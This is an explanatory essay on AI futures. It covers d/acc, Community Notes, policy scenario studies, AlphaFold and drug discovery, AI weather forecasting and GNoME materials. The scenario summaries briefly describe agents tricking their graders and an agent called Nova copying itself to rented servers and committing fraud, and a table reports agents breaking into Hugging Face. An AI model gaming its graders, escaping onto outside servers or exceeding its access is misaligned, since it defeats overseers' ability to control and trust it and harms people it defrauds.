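Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced d/acc in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argues that some technologies make attack easier and others make defence easier, and that the balance between them affects who holds power. Small communities can stay safe without a strong ruler where defence is easy, as in his example of mountainous Switzerland, but where attack is easy, people either get conquered or accept a powerful government that protects them. He therefore wants inventors and funders to concentrate on defence.

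In biology, Buterin favours cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and faster vaccines. Suppose each person who catches a new virus infects two others. If air filters and ultraviolet lamps prevent 40% of these infections, and home tests prevent 30% of the rest, each case leads to 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.84 new cases on average, and the outbreak shrinks. The filters work equally well whether the virus came from a bat or a laboratory, so nobody has to identify an attacker before using them.

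One of his examples from computer security is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. A woman could prove to a website that her official documents show she is over 18 without revealing even her name. The site would then have no passport scans for a hacker to steal.

For defence against false information, Buterin admires Community Notes, the system on the social network X that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and a program looks for notes that people with different views find helpful. It models the rating *r* that user *u* gives note *n* as

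*r* = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generously the user tends to rate, and *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ measures how well the note matches the user's outlook. *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. X shows a note publicly only if *i*ₙ is high enough.

Suppose 90% of the raters lean left and 10% lean right. A partisan note that appeals to 90% of the left and 10% of the right gets 82% approval overall, while a plain correction that appeals to 70% of each side gets 70%. A simple vote would favour the partisan note, but the formula attributes much of that note's support to shared outlook and ranks the correction higher. X doesn't need an official to decide which note is true, although a falsehood that both sides believe could still rank highly.

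### Who holds the controls

The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) associates tool AI with human oversight and democratic control, and d/acc with decentralised, defensive development. The two approaches can conflict because oversight requires somebody to decide which systems are acceptable and stop the others, and Buterin is wary of giving anyone that much power.

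For example, ten hospitals might want a program that recognises a new infection. In a tool AI world they would probably buy it from an approved company, and a regulator that found a fault could have it withdrawn within a day. Under d/acc, the hospitals could train it together without pooling their patients' records, and each could keep a copy. They would then not depend on a company that could raise the price or cut them off, but a regulator that found a fault could not be sure of removing every copy.

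Buterin doesn't think defence is enough, and in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later* he also supports legal liability for harm from AI. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial-scale AI hardware would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week.

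Each permission would apply to all such hardware or none, so the three bodies couldn't use it to shut down one company or country. Aguirre's remote "governor" could refuse permission to a single cluster, which makes it better for stopping one reckless developer, but whoever runs it could also use it against a rival. Under Buterin's method, a reckless developer could keep running its hardware as long as the permissions continued for everyone else.

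Buterin wants the pause to give people time to prepare, so he isn't proposing to renounce superintelligence. In the 2023 essay, he hopes people will eventually connect their minds closely to AI, for instance through brain–computer interfaces, and take part in superintelligence themselves.

Petrini and Erkers apply his ideas to more everyday matters, such as electricity and food. In their d/acc scenario, communities own solar panels and batteries that earn money by trading electricity with the main grid. When the grid fails, the communities disconnect from it and use their own power. AI software predicts demand and moves power between the grid, the batteries and electric cars. Local farms in shipping containers supplement large-scale agriculture, and scientists divide their careers between universities, companies, open-source projects and prediction markets.

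The scenario's business model is realistic because its most successful energy projects sell services to the grid instead of trying to disconnect from it. The reader of the launch post agreed but thought batteries were far too expensive for several days of backup. An average American home uses about 29 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, so it would need about seven home batteries of a common size to store three days' supply. The reader also thought that container farms waste energy if they rely on artificial light, and that most scientists would rather specialise.

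An acknowledged problem is that rich communities could afford several days of backup power while poorer ones would remain exposed to blackouts. Decentralised control doesn't by itself distribute protection evenly, and a national grid may well distribute it more evenly.

### Scenarios without a favourite

Petrini and Erkers wanted to show futures that people might choose, whereas Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wanted to help officials prepare for whatever happens. Working at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, they listed the main uncertainties, consulted experts and combined different assumptions into five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how few organisations control it. The web version, Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, recommends testing policies against all five scenarios.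 *AI 2030 Scenarios*, from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), has a similar set of five, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off".

"Plateau" is the closest of the five to a tool AI world, but nobody in it decides to stop. Companies run out of high-quality text to train on. They switch to training agents by trial and error with automatic grading, and the agents learn to trick the graders instead of mastering the tasks. (*AI in 2035*, another hopeful vision, also starts by assuming that there will be no fundamental leap towards AGI.)

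In the happier ending, "A Bright Winter", AI company shares collapse in 2027 but the products remain. By 2029, small models run offline on phones, and communities adapt them to their own languages. Doctors use AI for diagnosis and learn to check its recommendations. Writers and artists work with AI instead of losing their jobs to it, and most people have time to adjust. Tens of millions of people use AI companions, which have become more emotionally perceptive and more addictive.

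The world of "A Bright Winter" is safe partly because its AI is too weak to be very dangerous. No new bioweapon appears, in part because specialised biology models still can't accurately simulate particular viral mutations. Supporters of tool AI would make those same models as capable as possible to find medicines, so they couldn't rely on this weakness for safety and would need strict controls on who uses the best ones.

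Aguirre's hard cap on training is 10²⁷ operations. Even in the disappointing future of "Plateau", the largest models have used well over that by mid-2026. If AI does plateau, the cap would restrict systems that pose little danger.

The other ending, "Decentralised Mayhem", is a serious warning for d/acc. An American company releases a powerful model that anyone can download, with safeguards meant to stop people retraining it for crime. Governments welcome it, because public services can run it without sending sensitive data abroad. In December 2027 a research group breaks the safeguards, and criminals soon use altered copies to attack shops, delivery networks and town councils. Nobody can recall the copies, so small firms have to buy protection from the companies that sell closed models.

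In this scenario, decentralisation has come before defence, which is the order Buterin wants to avoid. But he can't easily enforce the opposite order, since any company can release a model before the councils have secured their computers. Governments eventually ban the open release of models above 10²⁶ operations, so they rely on central control after all.

"Diplomacy" assumes much stronger AI. A personal agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mainly through fraud. The loss is small, but the incident frightens governments into cooperating on safety. The United States and China later agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models, though both allow development to continue in private.

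In the "Licensed Utopia" ending, researchers learn to detect and then prevent deception inside AI models. A treaty sets a ceiling on AI capability, which member states review every year and can raise by a supermajority. Licensed companies pay a 25% tax on AI, and member states share the money according to population and need. World economic growth reaches 7% a year, medical care gets much better, and schools spend more time on critical thinking and mental health. Unemployment also rises where workers have little legal protection, and a few licensed companies become very powerful.

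Like Amodei's essay, this ending gets its largest benefits from AI well above the level that Aguirre would allow today. It also depends on millions of automated AI researchers to solve the safety problem, which a ban on recursive self-improvement would rule out. In the other ending, "Unstable Pause", safety research falls behind, partly because outside scientists can't study the secret models. By 2031 both countries are using those models for government science, officially as a trial. A delay is therefore much more useful if independent researchers can examine the systems it keeps off the market.

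### How the scenarios look in late 2026

Events have already overtaken several assumptions, mostly because agents have improved so quickly.

| What the scenario describes | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coding agents become routine in software teams ("Plateau") | On course. Use has grown quickly since late 2025 |
| General agents keep failing at long tasks ("Plateau") | Overtaken in software. The strongest agents have reached the limit of METR's test |
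| Money for large AI projects dries up ("Plateau") | Overtaken. The largest companies are still increasing their spending |
| An escaped agent alarms governments in late 2027 ("Diplomacy") | Partly overtaken. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| Citizens receive dividends from AI ("Tool AI") | Still at the stage of proposals in the United States |
| People keep the final judgement ("Tool AI") | Slipping in programming and less clear elsewhere |

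In "Diplomacy", the American president responds to Nova's escape by calling on companies to pause deployment. The real Hugging Face attack has not had a similar political effect, and Trump has since promised to encourage superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's bill is closer to the scenario's response, but it has not become law.

Governments also face little pressure yet to create dividend funds. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence, as of July 2026, that AI had widely disrupted the labour market. Voters may not demand a share in AI companies until many of them have lost work, and by then the shares could cost far more.

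Of everything in the tool scenario, agents most directly threaten people's final say. Anthropic's switch to automated checks doesn't rule out the scenario, because programmers can still set the goals and reject the finished work. But once companies have organised their work without people making the intermediate decisions, it will be harder to give those decisions back to them.

The Foresight Institute and the forecasting site Metaculus turned milestones from both scenarios into public questions and offered $5,000 for the best comments. The contest ended in November 2025, but Foresight is keeping the questions open for forecasts until 2030.

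Metaculus also asks when somebody will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, the system has to pass a demanding conversation test and assemble a complicated model car, among other things. The community's forecast has been late 2030 at one time and late 2032 at another. Both dates fall before 2035. If either is roughly right, technical limits won't bring about the tool scenario the way they do in "Plateau", and governments would have to keep companies from building such a system.

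## AlphaFold and the path from protein structures to medicines

The Foresight Institute's "Tool AI" scenario depends on specialised systems delivering much of what people hope for from AGI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is the best-known evidence that they can. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. But knowing a protein's shape is only an early step in developing a medicine, and AlphaFold has so far had much less effect on the later steps.

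### The folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The shape also matters for drug design, because most drugs work by attaching to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface.

Biologists can cheaply read the order of a protein's amino acids from DNA. To find its shape, they usually have to crystallize the protein and fire X-rays at it, or freeze it and use an electron microscope. The economists Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that a single structure can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more. Biologists have solved the structures of fewer than 0.1% of the proteins whose sequences they know.

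A computer can't try every shape a protein might take. If each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, the search would take about 5 × 10³⁴ seconds, which is more than 10¹⁷ times the age of the universe.

In 1994 computational biologists set up CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers collect protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published, and each team predicts them from the amino acid sequences alone. The main score, out of 100, measures how many amino acids a team has placed close enough to the right position. The judges treat a score of about 90 as equal to an experimental result. Until 2016 the winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2, a completely different model, averaged nearly 90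 at CASP14 in 2020.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins in other species. Suppose that in the human version of a protein, amino acid 12 has a positive charge and amino acid 57 has a negative one, so they attract each other. In the fish version, amino acid 12 is negative. If the two touch in the folded protein, the fish probably needed a change at 57 as well to keep the protein folded. If positions 12 and 57 change together across hundreds of species, they are probably neighbours in the folded protein, even though 44 amino acids separate them along the chain.

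Such clues can mislead, because if amino acids 12 and 57 touch, and 57 and 90 touch, then 12 and 90 may also change together without touching. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that deals with this by using two tables. One holds the related sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids. The network passes information back and forth between the tables, and uses two sides of each triangle of amino acids to correct its estimate of the third side. For example, if 12 is 6 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from 57, and 57 is 7 from 90, then 12 and 90 can't be more than 13 apart.

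A second part of the network turns the refined table into a shape. It starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and rotates each one separately, at first ignoring the bonds that hold the chain together, so it can correct one region without rearranging the rest. The whole network then takes its own result as input and runs again. It found the right shape early for one CASP14 protein, but for another the shape changed several times and settled only near the end.

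Jumper and colleagues trained the network on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. They then used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on both sets.

At CASP14, AlphaFold's median error in the position of protein backbones was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

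AlphaFold 2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well its position would agree with an experiment. A chemist might rely on a pocket that scores 95 and disregard a loose tail that scores 40. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* explains that low scores are normal in regions with no fixed structure. High scores don't guarantee accuracy. Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position.

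In July 2021, DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory put 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins, in a free database. A year later it held more than 200 million. The two organizations left out viral proteins for safety reasons, a precaution that Aguirre's three-part test would not have prompted.

### Effects on research

Hill and Stein used the release of the database as a natural experiment. They studied about 547,000 proteins, only a small share of which already had an experimental structure. AlphaFold added little to what biologists knew about the shapes of that small share, but it supplied the first structure for the rest. If the predictions were useful, research on the proteins without an experimental structure should have grown faster than research on those that had one.

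Papers about the newly predicted proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers about the others, depending on how Hill and Stein counted, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. For example, if papers about the newly predicted proteins grew by 34% and papers about the others by 10%, the relative rise would be 1.34/1.10 − 1, or about 22%. Papers about the newly predicted proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less likely that something else caused the change.

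These percentages measure a change in research direction, and some biologists may have moved from one group of proteins to the other. They also start from a low base, because the proteins with experimental structures previously had at least nine times as many papers each. The study is a working paper that has not yet gone through peer review, but its design is the strongest so far.

For example, the biochemist Andrea Pauli knew that a protein on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold provided a structure for Tmem81, a sperm protein whose role nobody knew. Pauli's team then guessed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise the egg, and confirmed this with experiments.

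Experimenters deposited about as many protein structures after July 2021 as before, and AlphaFold seems mainly to have made their work easier. To turn an X-ray pattern into a structure, crystallographers usually start from a model, such as the known structure of a similar protein. By early 2024, more than half of those who used this method on a protein with no similar experimental structure, and who reported their starting model, had used an AlphaFold prediction.

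Google DeepMind (2025) cites a more flattering figure, that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. The figure comes from the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group whose *Impacts of AI in science* acknowledges DeepMind's support. An increase that large is hard to reconcile with a flat total unless adopters differed from other researchers, and Hill and Stein cite research showing that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Some of the increase may also reflect a shift towards unfamiliar proteins. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out.

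Hill and Stein found no such increase in early drug research. They counted published laboratory tests of whether small molecules act on a given protein, and saw no shift towards the newly predicted proteins by 2024. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of these tests private. But the Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* also reports only moderate and mixed effects on patents and clinical articles.

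Hill and Stein suspect that drug research has to wait for more basic biology. Before chemists look for a molecule that blocks a protein, researchers have to find out whether blocking it would help a patient, which takes years of work on cells and animals. Papers on how the newly predicted proteins relate to disease had increased by 2024, so drug research may follow.

### Complexes, new proteins and genes

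AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a protein's default shape. But proteins bend, and many change shape when another molecule attaches. A drug designer often needs the shape a protein takes with a particular molecule in its pocket, and an experiment is usually still the best way to find it.

DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs, addressed part of the problem with AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including possible drugs. It starts with atoms in random positions and refines them step by step into a structure. The predicted structure is still static, so it doesn't show how the protein moves, and the method sometimes predicts an orderly structure for a region that has none. DeepMind also shared AlphaFold 3 less freely than the previous version. It published AlphaFold 3 without the code, released the code six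 months later after scientists protested, and gives the trained model only to academics who ask for it.

Protein design reverses the problem by starting with a shape and looking for a sequence that will fold into it. David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with Hassabis and Jumper, developed much of the field. His group's program RFdiffusion generates the backbone of a new protein, another program proposes sequences for it, and AlphaFold can check whether they are likely to fold as intended. In 2025 his team reported new proteins that protected mice from lethal doses of snake toxins, but nobody has yet shown that the proteins work in people.

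Only about 2% of human DNA contains instructions for building proteins, and much of the rest affects when and where cells use those instructions. AlphaGenome, which DeepMind introduced in June 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA as input and predicts how changing one of them would affect the activity of nearby genes. It could help biologists identify the genes behind a disease, which is closer to the gap that Hill and Stein found. But AlphaGenome predicts effects on molecules in a cell, and none of these programs was designed for the much harder task of predicting whether a patient's disease would improve.

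### Rentosertib, from target to trial

Rentosertib is probably the furthest-developed drug whose target and molecule both came from AI. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. About 5 million people have the disease, and they survive three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, which led the drug's main trial. Existing drugs slow the damage but can't stop it.

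Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used one AI program to rank proteins that might drive the scarring, and chose one called TNIK. A second program generated molecules that had to bond to a particular point on TNIK and fill a deep pocket nearby. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company chose a candidate drug about 18 months after choosing the target, then tested its safety in 78 healthy volunteers. Insilico had its candidate by early 2021, before DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, so the case is evidence about specialised AI in drug discovery generally, not about AlphaFold.

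Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported the phase 2a trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. Doctors at 21 hospitals and clinics in China treated 71 patients for 12 weeks, assigning them at random to four groups of about 18. Three groups took rentosertib, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the fourth took a placebo. Patients could continue their usual medicines.

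The trial's main purpose was to test safety. Among patients on the highest dose, 83% had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. Most events were manageable, but some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

Attention went to a secondary outcome, forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 ml) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6 ml), according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. The difference is about 119 ml, but a rough calculation from the two intervals gives it a range of about −10 to 250 ml. The drug may well work, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, though patients in the 60 mg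 group reported less trouble with coughing.

Boehringer Ingelheim tested a rival drug, nerandomilast, in a trial of 1,177 patients. *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that American patients on placebo lost about 258 ml of lung capacity over 52 weeks, while those on the higher dose lost about 126 ml. At the placebo rate, a patient would lose only about 60 ml in 12 weeks, so there is little decline for a drug to prevent in a 12-week trial.

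Insilico has since started a longer, phase 3 trial. It will compare rentosertib with a placebo over 52 weeks in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The main outcome is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity. The first patient took the drug in September 2026. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026), which would mean 2029 or 2030.

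### Where AI-discovered drugs fail

The most widely cited evidence on success rates is a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues of 75 AI-discovered drugs and vaccines that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the numbers behind their percentages. The usual rates in the table are approximate because published estimates vary with the period and the kind of drug.

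| Trial phase | Main question | AI-discovered | Usual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the drug safe, and how does the body handle it? | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40–65% |
| 2 | Does it seem to help patients? | 4 of 10 (40%) | 30–40% |
| 3 | Does it help in a large trial? | Too few results | Nearly 60% |

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that the body absorbs well and tolerates. Phase 2 also tests the idea behind the drug, such as whether blocking TNIK reduces scarring, and a better molecule won't help if that idea is wrong.

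If 100 ordinary drugs enter phase 1, 50 pass, and 40% of those pass phase 2, then 20 are left. At the rates for AI-discovered drugs, 88 would pass phase 1 and 35 would pass phase 2, so three-quarters more drugs would reach the final phase. But 53 of the AI-discovered drugs would fail in phase 2 and only 12 in phase 1, so better chemistry couldn't prevent most of the remaining failures.

The gain could also turn out to be smaller. With so few drugs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 97% in phase 1 and from about 12 to 74% in phase 2. AI companies may also have picked easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most of these programmes work with well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. And a company may stop developing a drug even after it passes a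 phase. Developers dropped DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug, after phase 1 even though it appeared safe.

Trials also take up most of the time. Insilico says in *AI Meets IPF* that it now gets from the start of a project to a candidate drug in an average of 13 months, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. Clinical development then takes a median of 8.3 years, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. Designing a drug faster does not shorten a trial in which patients must take it for 52 weeks.

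No newly designed drug that is clearly AI-discovered appears to have won approval by late 2026. Whether a drug counts as AI-discovered depends partly on the definition, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't record whether a company used AI, as IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) points out. In 2020, for example, the British company BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. The FDA approved that use in 2022, but chemists had designed the drug years earlier without AI.

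The candidate nearest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda, which has tested it in phase 3 trials with nearly 3,000 patients. The FDA is expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients within 16 weeks, over two and a half times the rate for Sotyktu, a rival drug.

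BioSpace describes zasocitinib as designed with AI, but its designers relied heavily on physics simulations, so not everybody would call it AI-designed. It blocks the same protein as Sotyktu, which regulators had already approved, so the designers knew that the target mattered and could concentrate on making a better molecule. If zasocitinib wins approval, that will be good evidence that computational tools can improve drugs against known targets, but little evidence about whether AI can find new targets.

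### Why it worked for proteins

AlphaFold is superhuman at a problem that had occupied biologists for half a century, and it needed no autonomy. It takes a sequence and returns coordinates, while biologists choose the protein and decide what to do with the answer. It learned from an archive that people had assembled, without choosing any experiments. Branwen expected systems that choose their own data to learn better than tools. Perhaps one would have learned faster here, but AlphaFold became superhuman without doing so.

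Few problems have been as well prepared for a narrow AI system as protein structure prediction was. Biologists have been adding structures to the Protein Data Bank since the early 1970s, and since the 1990s journals have required them to do so before publishing. They have solved the structures of roughly 130,000 distinct proteins, which would cost about $13 billion to measure again at $100,000 each. Cheap DNA sequencing added hundreds of millions of sequences to compare. The goal was also unusually clear, because CASP scored every team the same way and tested them on structures they could not have seen. Teams could therefore find out within months whether an idea worked.

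In phase 2, most drugs fail on the question of whether blocking one protein helps people with one disease. Researchers have no comparable archive of 130,000 answers to this question to train a model on. Getting one answer may take a trial like nerandomilast's, with over a thousand patients and a year of breathing tests. Companies often keep their failures private, so other researchers can't learn from them. A team that makes a new prediction may wait years to find out whether it was right.

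Governments that want more successes like AlphaFold would therefore probably do well to fund shared measurements, including the results of failed drug programmes, and to make companies publish them. None of the proposed ceilings on AI would prevent this. People who want stronger AI can reply that a system able to reason about a whole disease would choose better targets. That remains possible, since specialised tools have made no visible difference to phase 2 results so far. But a stronger system would start with the same limited patient data, and people would still have to run trials to collect more.

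## Weather forecasting and materials discovery

Researchers in weather forecasting and materials discovery have tried to match AlphaFold's success with specialised AI. Meteorologists now use AI models every day, while chemists are still arguing about whether the most famous AI-predicted materials are new and whether some of them can exist.

### Forecasting from past weather

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and solves physical equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. It calculates the weather a few minutes ahead, uses the result to calculate the next few minutes, and repeats this until the forecast covers ten days or more. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, runs its physical model, the IFS, on a supercomputer.

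A learned model takes much larger steps. Google DeepMind's GraphCast receives the weather at two moments six hours apart and predicts the weather six hours later. It then uses its prediction as the latest weather and repeats the process, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Its developers trained the network by giving it past weather, comparing its prediction with what happened next, and adjusting it to reduce the error. They didn't program any equations for wind or pressure.

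*GraphCast* (2022), a preprint that *Science* published in 2023, describes an AI model that was trained on weather from 1979 to 2017 and tested on 2018 against the best single forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The paper reports that the model needed less than a minute per forecast and was significantly more accurate on 90% of 1,380 test targets, each of which combined a quantity, such as temperature, with an altitude and a number of days ahead.

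Forecasters also need to know how uncertain a forecast is, so they run an ensemble of forecasts that differ slightly. If 20 out of 50 forecasts show a storm in Lisbon, the chance of a storm is about 40%. DeepMind's GenCast generates each 12-hour step of a forecast by refining random noise into plausible weather, and it produces an ensemble by repeating this process with different noise.

Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) report in *GenCast* that their model produces 15-day ensemble forecasts in eight minutes and beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. *Nature* published the work in December 2024. The comparison was slightly less direct than it sounds because, as *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) points out, the developers scored the two systems against different reconstructions of the weather.

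### The AIFS in daily use

ECMWF has run a learned model, the AIFS, operationally since 25 February 2025, and added an ensemble version that July. The AIFS is more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, for the vast majority of variables and forecast lengths, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a study of weather data for Alpine energy, reports that the AIFS produces a ten-day forecast in minutes on graphics chips and is about 1,000 times more energy-efficient than conventional systems.

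The second version, which went live on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026), also predicts ocean waves and snow cover. Developers checked its wave forecasts against buoy and satellite measurements. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that errors in wave height several days ahead were about 10% smaller than those of ECMWF's physical wave model. A ship's captain can therefore trust a six-day wave forecast from the new version about as much as a five-day one from the physical model.

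ECMWF still needs its physical forecasting system to run the AIFS, its AI system. Observations from satellites, balloons and ground stations don't cover the whole atmosphere, so ECMWF combines them with a short physical forecast to estimate the atmosphere's current state. The AIFS starts from that estimate. It also learned from ERA5, a "reanalysis" that ECMWF made by using a physical model to fill the gaps in decades of old observations. ECMWF trained the current ensemble version on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, then fine-tuned it on more recent operational estimates.

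This dependence caused problems in May 2026, when ECMWF also upgraded the IFS, which changed the AIFS's starting conditions. Developers had fine-tuned the AIFS on data from the new IFS, which helped, but some scores still got worse, most of all in the Arctic. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the AIFS ensemble still generally predicts Arctic temperatures better than the new IFS when both are tested against actual observations. ECMWF is developing a model that forecasts directly from observations, but *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a research project, so for now the learned models still depend on the physical ones.

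### Record heat

Models trained on past weather might fail when the weather is unlike anything in their data. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that these models underestimated how often records are broken and by how much, especially for heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, replied that such studies mostly compared two different kinds of forecast.

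Suppose there is an 80% chance that tomorrow's high will be 34°C and a 20% chance that it will be 40°C, which would be a record. Developers usually train single-forecast models to minimise squared error, which makes the average, 35.2°C, the best answer. Such a model would miss the record even if it had estimated the chances perfectly. A single run of a physical model predicts one possible outcome, so it will sometimes predict 40°C.

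Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensemble forecasts for all the world's land in 2022. Between 39 and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physical ensemble. The figure was 11 to 21% for an operational version of GenCast and 9 to 17% for its successor, WeatherNext 2. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 also scored 24% better than the physical ensemble at estimating the probability of a record.

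A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's misses to 9 to 16%, but its probabilities were still less accurate than the learned models'. The learned models' advantage also depends on the reference data. At 5,778 weather stations, they still did better than the uncorrected physical ensemble, but half of the records were hotter than any of the learned models' forecasts. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, the results were mixed.

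The study addresses the general claim about record heat fairly well, but it covers only one year and one variable, and it didn't test the AIFS. ECMWF has also improved its physical ensemble since 2022. Tropical cyclones and extreme rain are harder to assess because there are fewer cases, so it is still unclear whether learned models can predict events more severe than any in the historical record.

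### GNoME's crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures that should be stable. About 385,000 of these remained on the list of stable structures after DeepMind compared the new crystals with one another as well as with known ones.

GNoME generates variations on known crystals and new chemical formulas, and a neural network estimates their energy. DeepMind then checks the most promising candidates with quantum-mechanical calculations and trains the network on the results, as Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) describes.

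A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other compounds made from the same atoms has a lower energy. If a proposed crystal has an energy of −1.00 electronvolts per atom and the lowest-energy combination has −0.95, the crystal should not break down into that combination. But the margin is small, and someone may later find a combination with lower energy or an error in the calculation.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, examined 250 of the 2,047 entries for which DeepMind had published more detail, and ten chosen at random from the full list. They recognised all ten as close relatives of crystals in the standard database of known structures. More than 18,000 entries on the full list contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements found only in minute quantities. About 23,500 others contained technetium, neptunium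 or plutonium, so about 11% of the list was too radioactive for most uses.

Their most important objection is that the calculations put each element in its own positions in a crystal at absolute zero, while in a hot furnace similar elements usually mix at random. For example, GNoME proposed a compound that contains terbium and samarium in separate positions. These elements are so alike that they would almost certainly share positions, which would make the compound a simple variation on a known one.

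Cheetham and Seshadri found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. They still thought the underlying approach was sound, because many of the proposed formulas were chemically plausible, and they expected some of the listed compounds to be new.

*Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) later partly reconciled this criticism with DeepMind's claim. It compared 5,000 published GNoME entries with crystals reported since 1980. None had the same formula as a reported crystal, and only 3.6% used the same set of elements as one. But 77% combined elements in a known ratio, such as one atom each of three elements. The entries therefore seem to be mostly new combinations of elements in familiar proportions. DeepMind selected these 5,000 entries, so they may differ from the full list.

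Aykol (2024), in slides for Google DeepMind, counts 736 GNoME structures that experimenters had already made independently. These show that GNoME can predict real crystals, but not that its predictions led anyone to make them. A better example in the same slides is a set of new chlorides whose makers used GNoME's stability predictions to guide their experiments.

### The A-Lab's syntheses

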